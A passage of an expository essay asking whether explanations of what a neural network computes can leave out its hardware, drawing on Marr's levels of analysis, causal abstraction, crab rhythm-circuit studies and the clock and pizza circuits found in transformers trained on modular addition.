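# Whether explanations of what a neural network computes can ignore its hardware

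## Marr's three levels and what interpreting a network means

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind. No programmer wrote down the steps such a network follows, so researchers have to find them afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that cause it. Researchers in the field often say that they recover the algorithm the network runs. An algorithm is a procedure, and the same procedure can be carried out on a silicon chip, on paper or in a person's head, so it seems that an explanation of a network can leave out its hardware.

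Critics of that inference point to brains and brain-like devices. They argue that in these systems, wiring that forms by itself, the timing of signals and physical noise hide the computation from anyone who ignores the material. The disagreement is about explanation and prediction, not whether a machine could be conscious. Both sides use terms that the neuroscientist David Marr developed in the 1970s while studying vision.

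An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each input number by another number, called a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 5 and weights 3 and −1, its sum is 6 − 5 = 1. If its function turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others alone, its activation is also 1. Weights set how strongly one neuron's output affects the next neuron, and they stay the same from input to input while activations change. The weights are set by training, in which a program measures the network's errors on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them.

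### The cash register

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared understanding a brain to describing a gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density instead of writing an equation for each particle, and then try to show that this description agrees in principle with the one about particles. Marr thought that machines that process information also need several levels of description, and he explained three of them using a supermarket cash register.

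The *computational level* concerns what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds, taking a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to the number 7. Marr's explanation for why it adds rather than multiplies is that addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition. That is slightly too strong, because arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 and 4 make 1, also meets them all. A further condition, such as that one more priced item always raises the bill, would exclude clock arithmetic.

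Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* that commentators often keep the "what" of Marr's computational level and drop the "why". Their example is a brainstem circuit that turns signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position. The circuit computes an integral. The reason lies outside the circuit, in the eye, whose change of position is the integral of its velocity over time.

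The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations a system uses and the steps that transform them. Marr defines a representation as a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two. The representation also limits which steps can be used. A cash register that uses decimal digits can add the rightmost column first and carry 1 whenever a column comes to more than 9. For 37 + 25, the right column gives 2 with 1 to carry, and the left column gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62. Roman numerals would need a different and much clumsier procedure. Several algorithms are usually available even for a single representation, and one may be faster while another copes better with small errors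 in the data.

The *implementation level* concerns how those representations and steps are physically realised. A mechanical register carries with cogs and an electronic one with transistors, and a child who adds from right to left on paper may be following the same algorithm as either. Marr also describes a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to play noughts and crosses by the standard method that cannot lose. The physical material that carries out a computation is its *substrate*. A description is *substrate-independent* if it stays the same when a different substrate carries out the same computation. The rule about carrying is substrate-independent, whereas a count of the teeth on a cog applies only to machines that have cogs.

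Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". He thought hardware could affect the choice of algorithm. In a brain, he noted, connections outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, because nerve fibres can grow individually and in three dimensions. In the computers of his time, the wires lay more or less flat and were about as numerous as the logic gates, so the computers often had to do in sequence what a brain could do all at once. But a wide choice remained at every level, and he thought each level raised its own questions. He also thought different observations need explaining at different levels. The afterimage that follows a stare at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanisms. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and it presumably involves a brain circuit with two stable states. Yet few people would accept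 an explanation that left out the two ways of seeing the drawing as a solid object.

Because Marr's levels are only loosely coupled, many algorithms can produce the same results, so knowing what a device computes is not enough to determine how it works. Marr relied largely on errors to tell algorithms apart, since different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when the data run short or the task becomes too hard. Experiments on human perception persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. They replaced the algorithm but kept their account of the problem it solves.

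An earlier version of the scheme had four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguished the nature of a computation, the algorithm for it, the particular mechanisms that implement the algorithm, and the hardware that realises those mechanisms. They called these levels "nearly independent" but added that the available hardware determines which mechanisms a system can use. *Vision* combines mechanisms and hardware into a single level. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding Framework, Revised*, recalls the book's message as being that the levels are independent, so a software engineer need not know the hardware in great detail. He argues that the connections between levels now deserve more attention. How far the levels can be separated is still in dispute.

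### Recovering an algorithm from a network

Interpretability researchers tend to describe their work in terms of software. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens it to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that people mostly cannot read. In the analogy, a network's weights are the binary, and its architecture, the fixed plan of how its neurons connect, is the virtual machine that runs it. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah stresses that, unlike ordinary software development, training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights without producing anything like source code. Interpretability would have to write that missing source code. Bereska and Gavves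 (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the full ambition as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, which is a program written for human readers.

To explain what a network computes, a researcher proposes an algorithm, links each of its variables to an internal state of the network, and tests the links by *intervention*, which means setting an internal state and checking whether the algorithm predicts the effect. The rule that assigns each low-level state of the network to a state of the algorithm is called an *abstraction map*.

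Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and a researcher suspects that it carries the way the cash register does, with one group of activations holding the carry. The researcher can test this with a method called activation patching. The sum 37 + 25 produces a carry and 31 + 25 does not, so the researcher records that group of activations while the network computes 37 + 25, then runs the network on 31 + 25 and overwrites the same group with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 66 instead of 56. If it still answers 56, the activations do not do what the researcher thought, even if they closely track the carry on ordinary inputs.

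Correlation alone is therefore not enough to show that a pattern of activations represents a property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions for representation, and the example meets all of them. The activations must hold information about the carry. The network must use that information, so that deleting it makes the sums worse. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the carry, so that inserting the wrong value produces a predictable mistake.

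The same authors distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, if a network adds by carrying digits, an explanation on which it counts up one unit at a time could get every sum right and still be wrong about how the network adds. This is Marr's problem of many algorithms for one task. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can inspect and change a network's intermediate states, whereas researchers who study perception have to work largely from errors.

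Much published work stops short of this standard. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and offer its location as the explanation, without saying what operation the component performs. They cite research on factual recall in GPT models, in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not tell researchers where to intervene to edit it effectively. Similarly, showing that some activations matter to addition does not show that they hold a carry.

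### The explanation that is always available

For any network *f* that gives output *y* for input *x*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the "straightforward explanation" as the trace of *f*(*x*), the record of every multiplication, addition and other operation that leads from *x* to *y*. The trace is complete, requires no research, and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives *y* for *x*. They consider it a poor explanation in most cases because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

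A full trace of a network's arithmetic is a poor explanation of what the network computes. A language model with a billion weights, all of them in use, performs roughly a billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it reads. A person checking one multiplication per second, day and night, would need about 32 years to get through the trace for a single word. That person would then know why this input gave this output but would have no general rule for predicting the next one, whereas the rule for carrying in decimal addition takes two lines and covers every sum.

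Bechtel and Shagrir make a related argument about biology. Some patterns of organisation produce the same result in many different mechanisms, and without them scientists could only write down equations for each mechanism and simulate it. For instance, two components that suppress each other can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input falls much lower. Models of gene regulation show this over a broad range of settings, and the diagram of the pattern does not specify what the two components are. An algorithmic explanation of a network is useful for the same reason, provided that a short one exists.

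That proviso matters because a system can be *opaque*, meaning that we fail to explain it, either because nobody can read its states or because no short description fits them. Anyone who has the weights of a network on an ordinary digital computer can record every activation, so the remaining difficulty is finding a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field rests on an unproven conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour if someone gives them the right explanation.

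### Two meanings of "implementation"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the trace at Marr's implementation level. But the trace is a list of numbers, with no record of voltages or transistors, and any machine that did the arithmetic exactly would produce the same list. So an explanation can be at the implementation level, in one common use of the phrase, and still ignore the hardware.

Researchers disagree about what belongs at the implementation level of a neural network. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put artificial neurons, the circuits they form and activation patching there, and describe this as examining the model's physical substrate. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the example of a cash register, whose implementation level consists of mechanical devices or silicon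 circuits. They treat sets of artificial neurons as the equivalent in a network, and conclude that most interpretability research so far has dealt with implementation. Other writers assign processors, memory chips and disk drives to that level, and classify the search for circuits in a network as algorithmic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include both the multiplications by the weights and the accelerator chips that perform them.

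The first usage comes naturally from neuroscience, where a neuron is a physical object. An artificial neuron is instead a step in a program, and the weights are numbers in a file that an engineer can copy from one computer to another. Vilas and colleagues mark this difference by calling the network a "virtual substrate", and Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks "blur the line" between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

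Although Marr and Poggio proposed their four levels in 1976 for the nervous system, those levels suit a trained network better than the three Marr proposed in 1982. The table applies the four levels to a mechanical cash register and to a network that adds numbers.

| Level in Marr and Poggio | Mechanical cash register | Trained network that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the computation | Addition, because of what shoppers expect of a bill | Addition, because training penalises wrong sums |
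| Algorithm | Decimal digits with carrying | The procedure that researchers hope to find |
| Commitment to mechanisms | One ten-position wheel per digit, each able to advance the next | Weights and activations |
| Hardware | Metal parts | A chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU) |

"Interpretability can ignore the implementation" can therefore mean two things. It may mean that an explanation can ignore the weights and activations. Mechanistic interpretability can't do this, because it tests its explanations by changing activations. Or it may mean that an explanation can ignore the chip, as nearly all researchers in the field do, usually without comment. From here on, *network* refers to the weights and activations, *hardware* refers to the chip or tissue that carries out the computation, and any statement about implementation specifies which one it concerns.

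The distinction is easy to draw for a GPU but harder for nerve tissue. A GPU can load one file of weights and later replace it with another, whereas the strength of a connection in nerve tissue is a physical property of a particular synapse and isn't stored in a file that can be copied.

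## The argument for ignoring the hardware and the argument against it

The argument for ignoring the hardware has two premises. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the algorithm that a network runs, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware. An explanation that gives the algorithm can therefore leave the hardware out. Few researchers would dispute the first premise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places the field's target at Marr's algorithmic level, between low-level detail such as weights and the bare relation of inputs to outputs. The second premise is older than the field and comes from the philosophy of mind.

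### Multiple realizability

A state or process is *multiply realizable* if physically different systems can have it. In *Psychological Predicates*, Hilary Putnam (1967) argued that mental states such as pain are multiply realizable. If pain were a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus in pain would all have to be in that state, even though their nervous systems differ greatly. Putnam thought it more likely that they share a functional state, defined by its typical causes and effects. He modelled such states on those of an abstract computing machine, whose transition table does not specify what the machine is made of.

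In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor applied the idea to scientific laws. According to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives good money out of circulation. Money can be coins, banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque, and no physical description covers all of these and nothing else. If economists had to use only physical terms, they could not state the law. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have laws of their own, even though every event they describe is physical.

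*Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (Putnam, 1975) describes a board with a round hole and a square hole, each one inch across, and a cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side. The peg passes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought this geometry explained the result far better than a calculation of every particle's path would. The explanation applies equally to wood and steel, but it relies on one physical fact, that the peg and the board are rigid. Someone could squeeze a soft wax peg through the round hole, so the geometry would give the wrong prediction for wax.

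### Stating, finding and predicting

The claim that interpretability can ignore the hardware combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that researchers can state the explanation without mentioning the hardware, as Putnam did with the peg. The second is that they can find the explanation without studying the hardware. The third, and most demanding, is that the explanation still predicts what the system will do, including how it will fail, when the hardware changes.

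A mechanical cash register shows how some of these claims can hold while others fail. Anyone can state the rule for carrying without mentioning cogs. But a researcher might have to open the case and watch the wheels to find out whether the register uses that rule, and the rule can't be used to predict which column will start to slip as the cogs' teeth wear down. For each of the seven cases that follow, from a small trained transformer to self-assembled nanowires, the question is which of these claims hold.

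### A test for running an algorithm

All three claims assume there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. An early proposal was that a system runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states so that the transitions match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces this proposal to Putnam's 1967 paper. Critics objected that the condition is too easy to satisfy, because with enough freedom in choosing the map, one could say that a rock runs almost any program.

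Causal abstraction is a stricter version of the idea. In its simplest form, it requires that

t(L(s)) = H(t(s)) for every low-level state s.

Here L advances the physical system one step, H advances the algorithm one step, and t is the abstraction map. Advancing the system one step and then translating the result with t must give the same answer as translating first and then advancing the algorithm one step.

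Suppose a system has four low-level states, or microstates, numbered 1 to 4, and the map t sends 1 and 2 to A, and 3 and 4 to B. The table gives the system's original transitions and a version with one transition changed.

| s | t(s) | Original L(s) | t of that state | Changed L(s) | t of that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | B | 3 | B |
| 2 | A | 4 | B | 1 | A |
| 3 | B | 1 | A | 1 | A |
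| 4 | B | 2 | A | 2 | A |

In the original system, both microstates in A lead to B and both microstates in B lead to A. The map passes the test with the algorithm "A goes to B, B goes to A", and someone who knows only that the system is in A can predict that it will go to B. In the changed system, microstate 2 goes to 1 instead of 4. Microstate 1 still leads to B, but microstate 2 now leads to A, so A no longer has a single successor and no choice of H can make the equation true.

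A system can have a short description even when one map of it fails. If C contains microstates 1 and 4, and D contains 2 and 3, then C always leads to D and D always leads to C. The changed system therefore runs the same two-state algorithm as before under a new map. Splitting A into its two microstates does not give a description shorter than the system itself. B would then have two successors, because 3 leads to 1 and 4 leads to 2, and splitting B as well would bring back all four microstates.

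Wherever the changed system starts, it settles within two steps into alternating between microstates 1 and 3, where the old map is always right. A researcher who watched the system only after it had settled would miss the fault, which appears if someone puts the system into microstate 2. The test therefore covers every state, including those that the system does not reach when left alone.

In most systems, a researcher can change one part while the others carry on as usual. Each such intervention must correspond to a change in the algorithm that has the same effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small artificial network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. In the network, one neuron computes the first input minus the second, another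 computes the second minus the first, and both turn negative results into zero. Their outputs are therefore equal only when the inputs match. Two more neurons do the same for the last pair. The map translates equal outputs from a pair of neurons as "match", and leaves out the four neurons of the next layer. It translates a final output of zero as the algorithm's 1, and a positive output as the algorithm's 0.

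On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so the algorithm's output is 0. Suppose a researcher overwrites the first two neurons with the values they have on the input 0, 0, 0, 0. In the algorithm, this corresponds to setting the first check to "match", which changes the output to 1. The network's output drops from a positive number to zero, which under the map is the same change from 0 to 1. This is activation patching again, and causal abstraction defines which result counts as a success.

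The choice of map is still open to dispute. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit in which one component checks the first pair, a second component works out the whole answer from all four inputs, and the output copies the second component. Nothing reads the first. It would be odd to say that this circuit makes two checks and compares them, yet a reversible recoding of its states turns it into a circuit that does. The recoding passes the test because it allows unusual interventions. To set the missing check to "match", a researcher has to copy the first component's value into the second, which means doing part of the computation by hand. Researchers who use elaborate maps on complicated hardware run the same risk of attributing to the hardware a computation that the map performs.

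Causal abstraction also makes the argument for ignoring hardware more precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if one map passes the test and a second map passes it on the result, the combined map passes too. For a network on a GPU, the first map leads from voltages to the network's numbers, and the second leads from those numbers to an algorithm. Chip designers use noise margins and clocks to make sure the first map holds, so interpretability researchers can take it for granted and work on the second. Nerve tissue has no intermediate file of numbers, so neuroscientists have to map the tissue to the algorithm themselves.

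The same paper deals with deterministic networks, so it leaves probability out of the theory. The natural extension to noisy devices would require every microstate in A to have the same probability of leading to B.

### Why the levels might not separate

In 2024, the *Journal of Physiology* published a debate about Marr's levels between the neuroscientists Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel. Pillow (2024) accepts in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* that the levels separate well in digital computers. An introductory course can present the problem of sorting a list and then teach several algorithms for it without discussing any particular machine. He doubts that the same approach suits brains, and quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that Marr must be wrong if the connections between neurons *are* the computation. Pillow adds that neuromorphic computing,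 which builds hardware modelled on nervous systems, conflicts with the separation. In his view, deep learning does too, because a network's architecture and learning rule often determine what it can compute.

The example of deep learning is weaker than it looks, because architecture and learning rules belong to the network, and an engineer can move both from one GPU to another. They show that an algorithm depends on the network that runs it, which interpretability researchers already accept, but not that it depends on the chip.

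Pillow's historical examples concern how scientists find explanations. Marr recommended starting with the problem a system solves. This approach worked for locating sounds. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along delay lines to cells that respond when both signals arrive together, long before experiments gave evidence of such circuits. The approach did not work for recognising objects, where Marr's own schemes failed and networks trained on large datasets outperformed them. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, by studying brain activity without a theory of the problem to guide them. These examples are good evidence that researchers need to study tissue to find the algorithm, but they don't settle whether the finished explanation has to mention tissue.

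In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini explains why studying the tissue should help. He restores the level that Marr dropped from his scheme with Poggio and calls it *architecture*. An algorithm can run only on components that can perform its steps, so evidence about neurons narrows down the possible architectures, which narrows down the possible algorithms. Piccinini uses this argument against Fodor's theory that thinking consists of digital operations on language-like symbols, because he holds that neurons do not encode information digitally.

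*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that researchers can't ignore the hardware even of a universal computer, which can run any program, because they would first have to know that the machine is universal and could learn this only by studying it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) similarly argues that practical limits at the lower levels restrict which algorithms a brain can use, and so help researchers infer the algorithm from recordings.

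Corey Maley objects that an explanation of an analogue computer's algorithm cannot leave out its hardware. In a liquid thermometer, a taller column represents a higher temperature, whereas the numeral 21 on a digital display is no taller than the numeral 19. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, rejects the usual view that analogue machines are those that vary continuously, and cites historical analogue computers that worked in discrete steps. A clock hand that moves in jumps still represents the time by its angle. Maley (2021), in *The Physicality of Representation*, concludes that Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels merge in analogue computers, because the physical quantity is itself the representation. If brains are analogue, this would apply to them too, leaving two of Marr's three levels.

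Even so, the same analogue computation can run on different substrates. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a suitable electrical circuit obey the same differential equation, and engineers have long used such circuits to study mechanical vibrations. The equation applies only if some physical quantity varies in the right way, but that quantity can be a position or an electric charge. Maley is right that an explanation of an analogue computer has to refer to physical quantities, but it can leave open which ones and so apply to more than one substrate.

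The objections from neuromorphic engineering are more specific. *Neuromorphic Programming* (Abreu and Pedersen, 2024) lists five ways in which brain-like hardware breaks the assumptions of ordinary programming. The paper is about programming such machines, but most of the five also affect anyone trying to work out what a machine is doing.

Digital computers and neurons differ in how timing affects their results. A digital computer's clock puts its steps in order, and running the clock more slowly does not change the answer. Neurons operate in continuous physical time, so the length of a delay can affect the result. An explanation can include the delay as a number, but an ordered list of steps without the delays would be incomplete.

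Plasticity raises a harder problem because the hardware may change while it is computing. Abreu and Pedersen use a criterion from Clare Horsman and colleagues, under which a machine carries out a computation if a known way of encoding the inputs and decoding the outputs gives approximately the right answers. This criterion is looser than causal abstraction because it ignores intermediate states, so a machine that looked up every answer in a table would satisfy it. Yet even under this criterion, if the machine changes as it runs, as a learning device does, the model of the computation must include the change unless the change leaves the answers unaffected.

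Engineers can often read only part of the state of an analogue neuromorphic chip, which limits what researchers can find. They cannot patch an activation that they can neither record nor set, and an explanation might be correct without anyone being able to confirm it.

The other two items on the list, randomness and the spreading of information over many units, are not strong objections. An algorithm can include random steps, and networks on GPUs also spread information over many neurons.

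Some engineers go further than these arguments justify. In Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022), Giacomo Indiveri, who directs the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, says that the brain has no distinction between algorithm and substrate. He concludes that engineers get the best results by developing the two together. That may well be true, but someone could still describe the finished machine's algorithm separately from its hardware.

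### Replies to the critics

Lengyel defended Marr's levels in the same debate. The University of Basel's *Three Levels of Analyses*, a course page, describes his approach as pluralistic and says it builds on Marr's insight and extends it to present-day computational neuroscience. Pillow complained that Marr favoured the computational level, but a pluralist can reply that scientists can use the levels to keep different questions apart without ranking them or agreeing that research must start at the top. Pluralism is less help against the complaint that the levels do not separate in tissue, because whether they do depends on the particular tissue and can't be settled by a general defence of the framework.

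Another reply is that a messy substrate may still realise a clean *virtual machine*, a layer that follows simple rules although the parts beneath it do not. Digital chips work this way, since their transistors are analogue devices with noisy voltages. Noise is harmless as long as it only moves the system between microstates that the map treats as the same and that have the same high-level successor. In the original four-state system, microstates 1 and 2 both lead to B, so random swaps between them make no difference. In the changed system, the same swaps determine whether A leads to B or back to A.

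Critics cannot show that hardware matters just by pointing out that it is noisy or complicated, because such hardware can still have a level of description at which those details can be ignored. Chip designers make sure that chips have such a level, but nobody did so for nerve tissue or self-assembled nanowire networks, so researchers have to find out whether those systems have one.

### Similar rhythms from different crabs

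Multiple realizability began as an argument about imagined creatures and machines, but the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters lets researchers test it on real nerve tissue. This cluster of about 30 neurons controls the animal's stomach muscles. Neuroscientists can identify the same neurons in each animal, and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about once a second.

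Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, asked how much the circuits that produce this rhythm can differ. They modelled the circuit as three cells, one for each group of neurons. For each cell they chose five or six versions with different densities of ion channels, the pores that let electric current through a neuron's membrane. They also gave each of the seven synapses five or six strengths. They simulated every combination, just over 20 million circuits in all. About 450,000, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm with timing in the range found in real animals. Some of these circuits had nearly identical rhythms despite very different synapses and ion channels.

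In *Variable Channel Expression in Identified Single and Electrically Coupled Neurons in Different Animals*, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder (2006) measured the same identified neuron in different crabs and found that three of its potassium currents differed two- to fourfold between animals. So the variation in the models is not just an artefact of the simulation.

These results give multiple realizability qualified support. Prinz and her colleagues selected circuits by the rhythm they produced, and the strength of a synapse corresponds to a weight in an artificial network, so they found many networks with the same behaviour. They did not establish whether those networks also share an algorithm, or whether one network could run on different hardware. So many circuits produce the same rhythm that researchers cannot identify the circuit in a particular crab from a recording of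 its rhythm alone.

Warming a circuit is a way to test whether a description that ignores the hardware still predicts the rhythm when the hardware changes. Warming speeds up different ion channels and synapses by different amounts, which could disrupt the rhythm. Lamont Tang and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed ganglia of the crab *Cancer borealis* from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm became about four times as fast, but each group of neurons kept almost exactly the same place in the cycle. A description of the order and relative timing of the bursts, with no mention of ion channels, remained accurate over the whole range.

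In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang and colleagues kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks and then warmed their isolated ganglia. Between 11 and 23 °C, the speed and relative timing of the rhythm did not differ between the three groups. Above 23 °C, ganglia from cold-kept crabs produced less regular rhythms than ganglia from warm-kept crabs, and relative timing varied more between animals. At more extreme temperatures, the rhythm broke down reversibly. Tang and colleagues took the increased variation as a sign that the underlying circuits differed in ways that had not shown at moderate temperatures.

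The crabs behaved somewhat like the changed four-state system, which looked normal until something put it into microstate 2. The order and relative timing of the bursts predict what a crab's ganglion will do at 15 °C, but not how a particular crab's rhythm will break down in extreme heat, because the order and timing are the same in a crab kept at 7 °C and one kept at 19 °C.

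## Modular addition: one task, several circuits, one disputed algorithm

A small transformer trained to do modular addition is the easiest of the seven cases to study, because researchers can read and overwrite every number inside it. Transformers are the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Modular addition, written a + b mod n, means adding two whole numbers between 0 and n − 1, dividing by n and keeping the remainder. With n = 12, 9 and 4 make 1, as on a clock. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 7 comes after 6, and has to choose the right answer from n symbols.

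### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for n = 113. At first it memorised them, scoring perfectly on the training pairs and badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Memorised answers could not produce this accuracy on unseen pairs, so Nanda and colleagues looked in the weights and activations for a general procedure.

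A transformer begins by replacing each symbol with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In this network the embeddings arranged the input numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, so its position is (cos(wa), sin(wa)). Counting from 0 to n goes round the circle k times. The network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

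Next, the network adds the angles. The standard identities are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the sum is automatically reduced to its remainder. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) on each circle and adds up the scores. Each cosine reaches its maximum, 1, at the right answer. With a single circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At frequency 1, for example, an answer one too high would score 0.998. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

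Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with that sum reduced the network's error on unseen pairs further.

### The clock and the pizza

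In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with n = 59 and found a second circuit (a group of parts that together carry out a computation). They named Nanda's circuit the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

The clock has to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b. A transformer can do this with *attention*, which passes information between positions in the input and calculates each position's weight from the input itself. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with constant attention weights. The second network could only add the two embeddings before passing them to its neurons, yet it also learned the task.

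The pizza works with the midpoint between the two embeddings, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The right-hand brackets contain a vector that depends only on the sum of the inputs. The factor in front scales or reverses that vector, depending on the difference between the inputs. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network must identify which line a midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

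The table gives both vectors for three pairs when n = 59 and the frequency is 1. All three pairs have the answer 12. For example, 21 + 50 = 71, and 71 − 59 = 12.

| Pair | Clock's vector | Pizza's averaged vector | Length of pizza's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | (0.289, 0.957) | (0.798, 0.593) | 0.99 |
| (1, 11) | (0.289, 0.957) | (0.692, 0.514) | 0.86 |
| (21, 50) | (0.289, 0.957) | (−0.021, −0.016) | 0.03 |

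The clock's vector is the same in every row and always has length 1. The pizza's vector has length |cos(π(a − b)/59)|. The numbers 21 and 50 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint lies close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

The midpoint gives half the angle that the network needs. To double it without multiplying, the pizza uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This is exact at 0 and 45 degrees, and gives 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5 degrees. Neurons that turn negative sums into zero can compute an absolute value in pairs, with one neuron taking x and the other −x. The two circuits therefore give a candidate answer c these scores:

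clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), approximately.

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza's lead over the wrong answers shrinks as the inputs approach opposite points on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell their networks apart. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A circuit that depends only on the sum of the embeddings should respond identically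 to both. The similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary-attention network.

Using several circles makes up for most of the pizza algorithm's weak spots, which are input pairs whose averaged vector on a given circle is too short to give a usable signal. The constant-attention network mainly used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For the pair (21, 50), the averaged vectors on the corresponding circles have lengths of about 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39, so the second and third circles still give a usable signal.

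When Zhong and colleagues varied the mixture of constant and ordinary attention, networks with more ordinary attention tended towards the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched. Both circuits need circular embeddings, but only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for them. For networks with two to four layers, the proportion was 6 to 12 per cent. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks for later study.

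### One algorithm or several

If two networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms, an explanation of one may not carry over to the other. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

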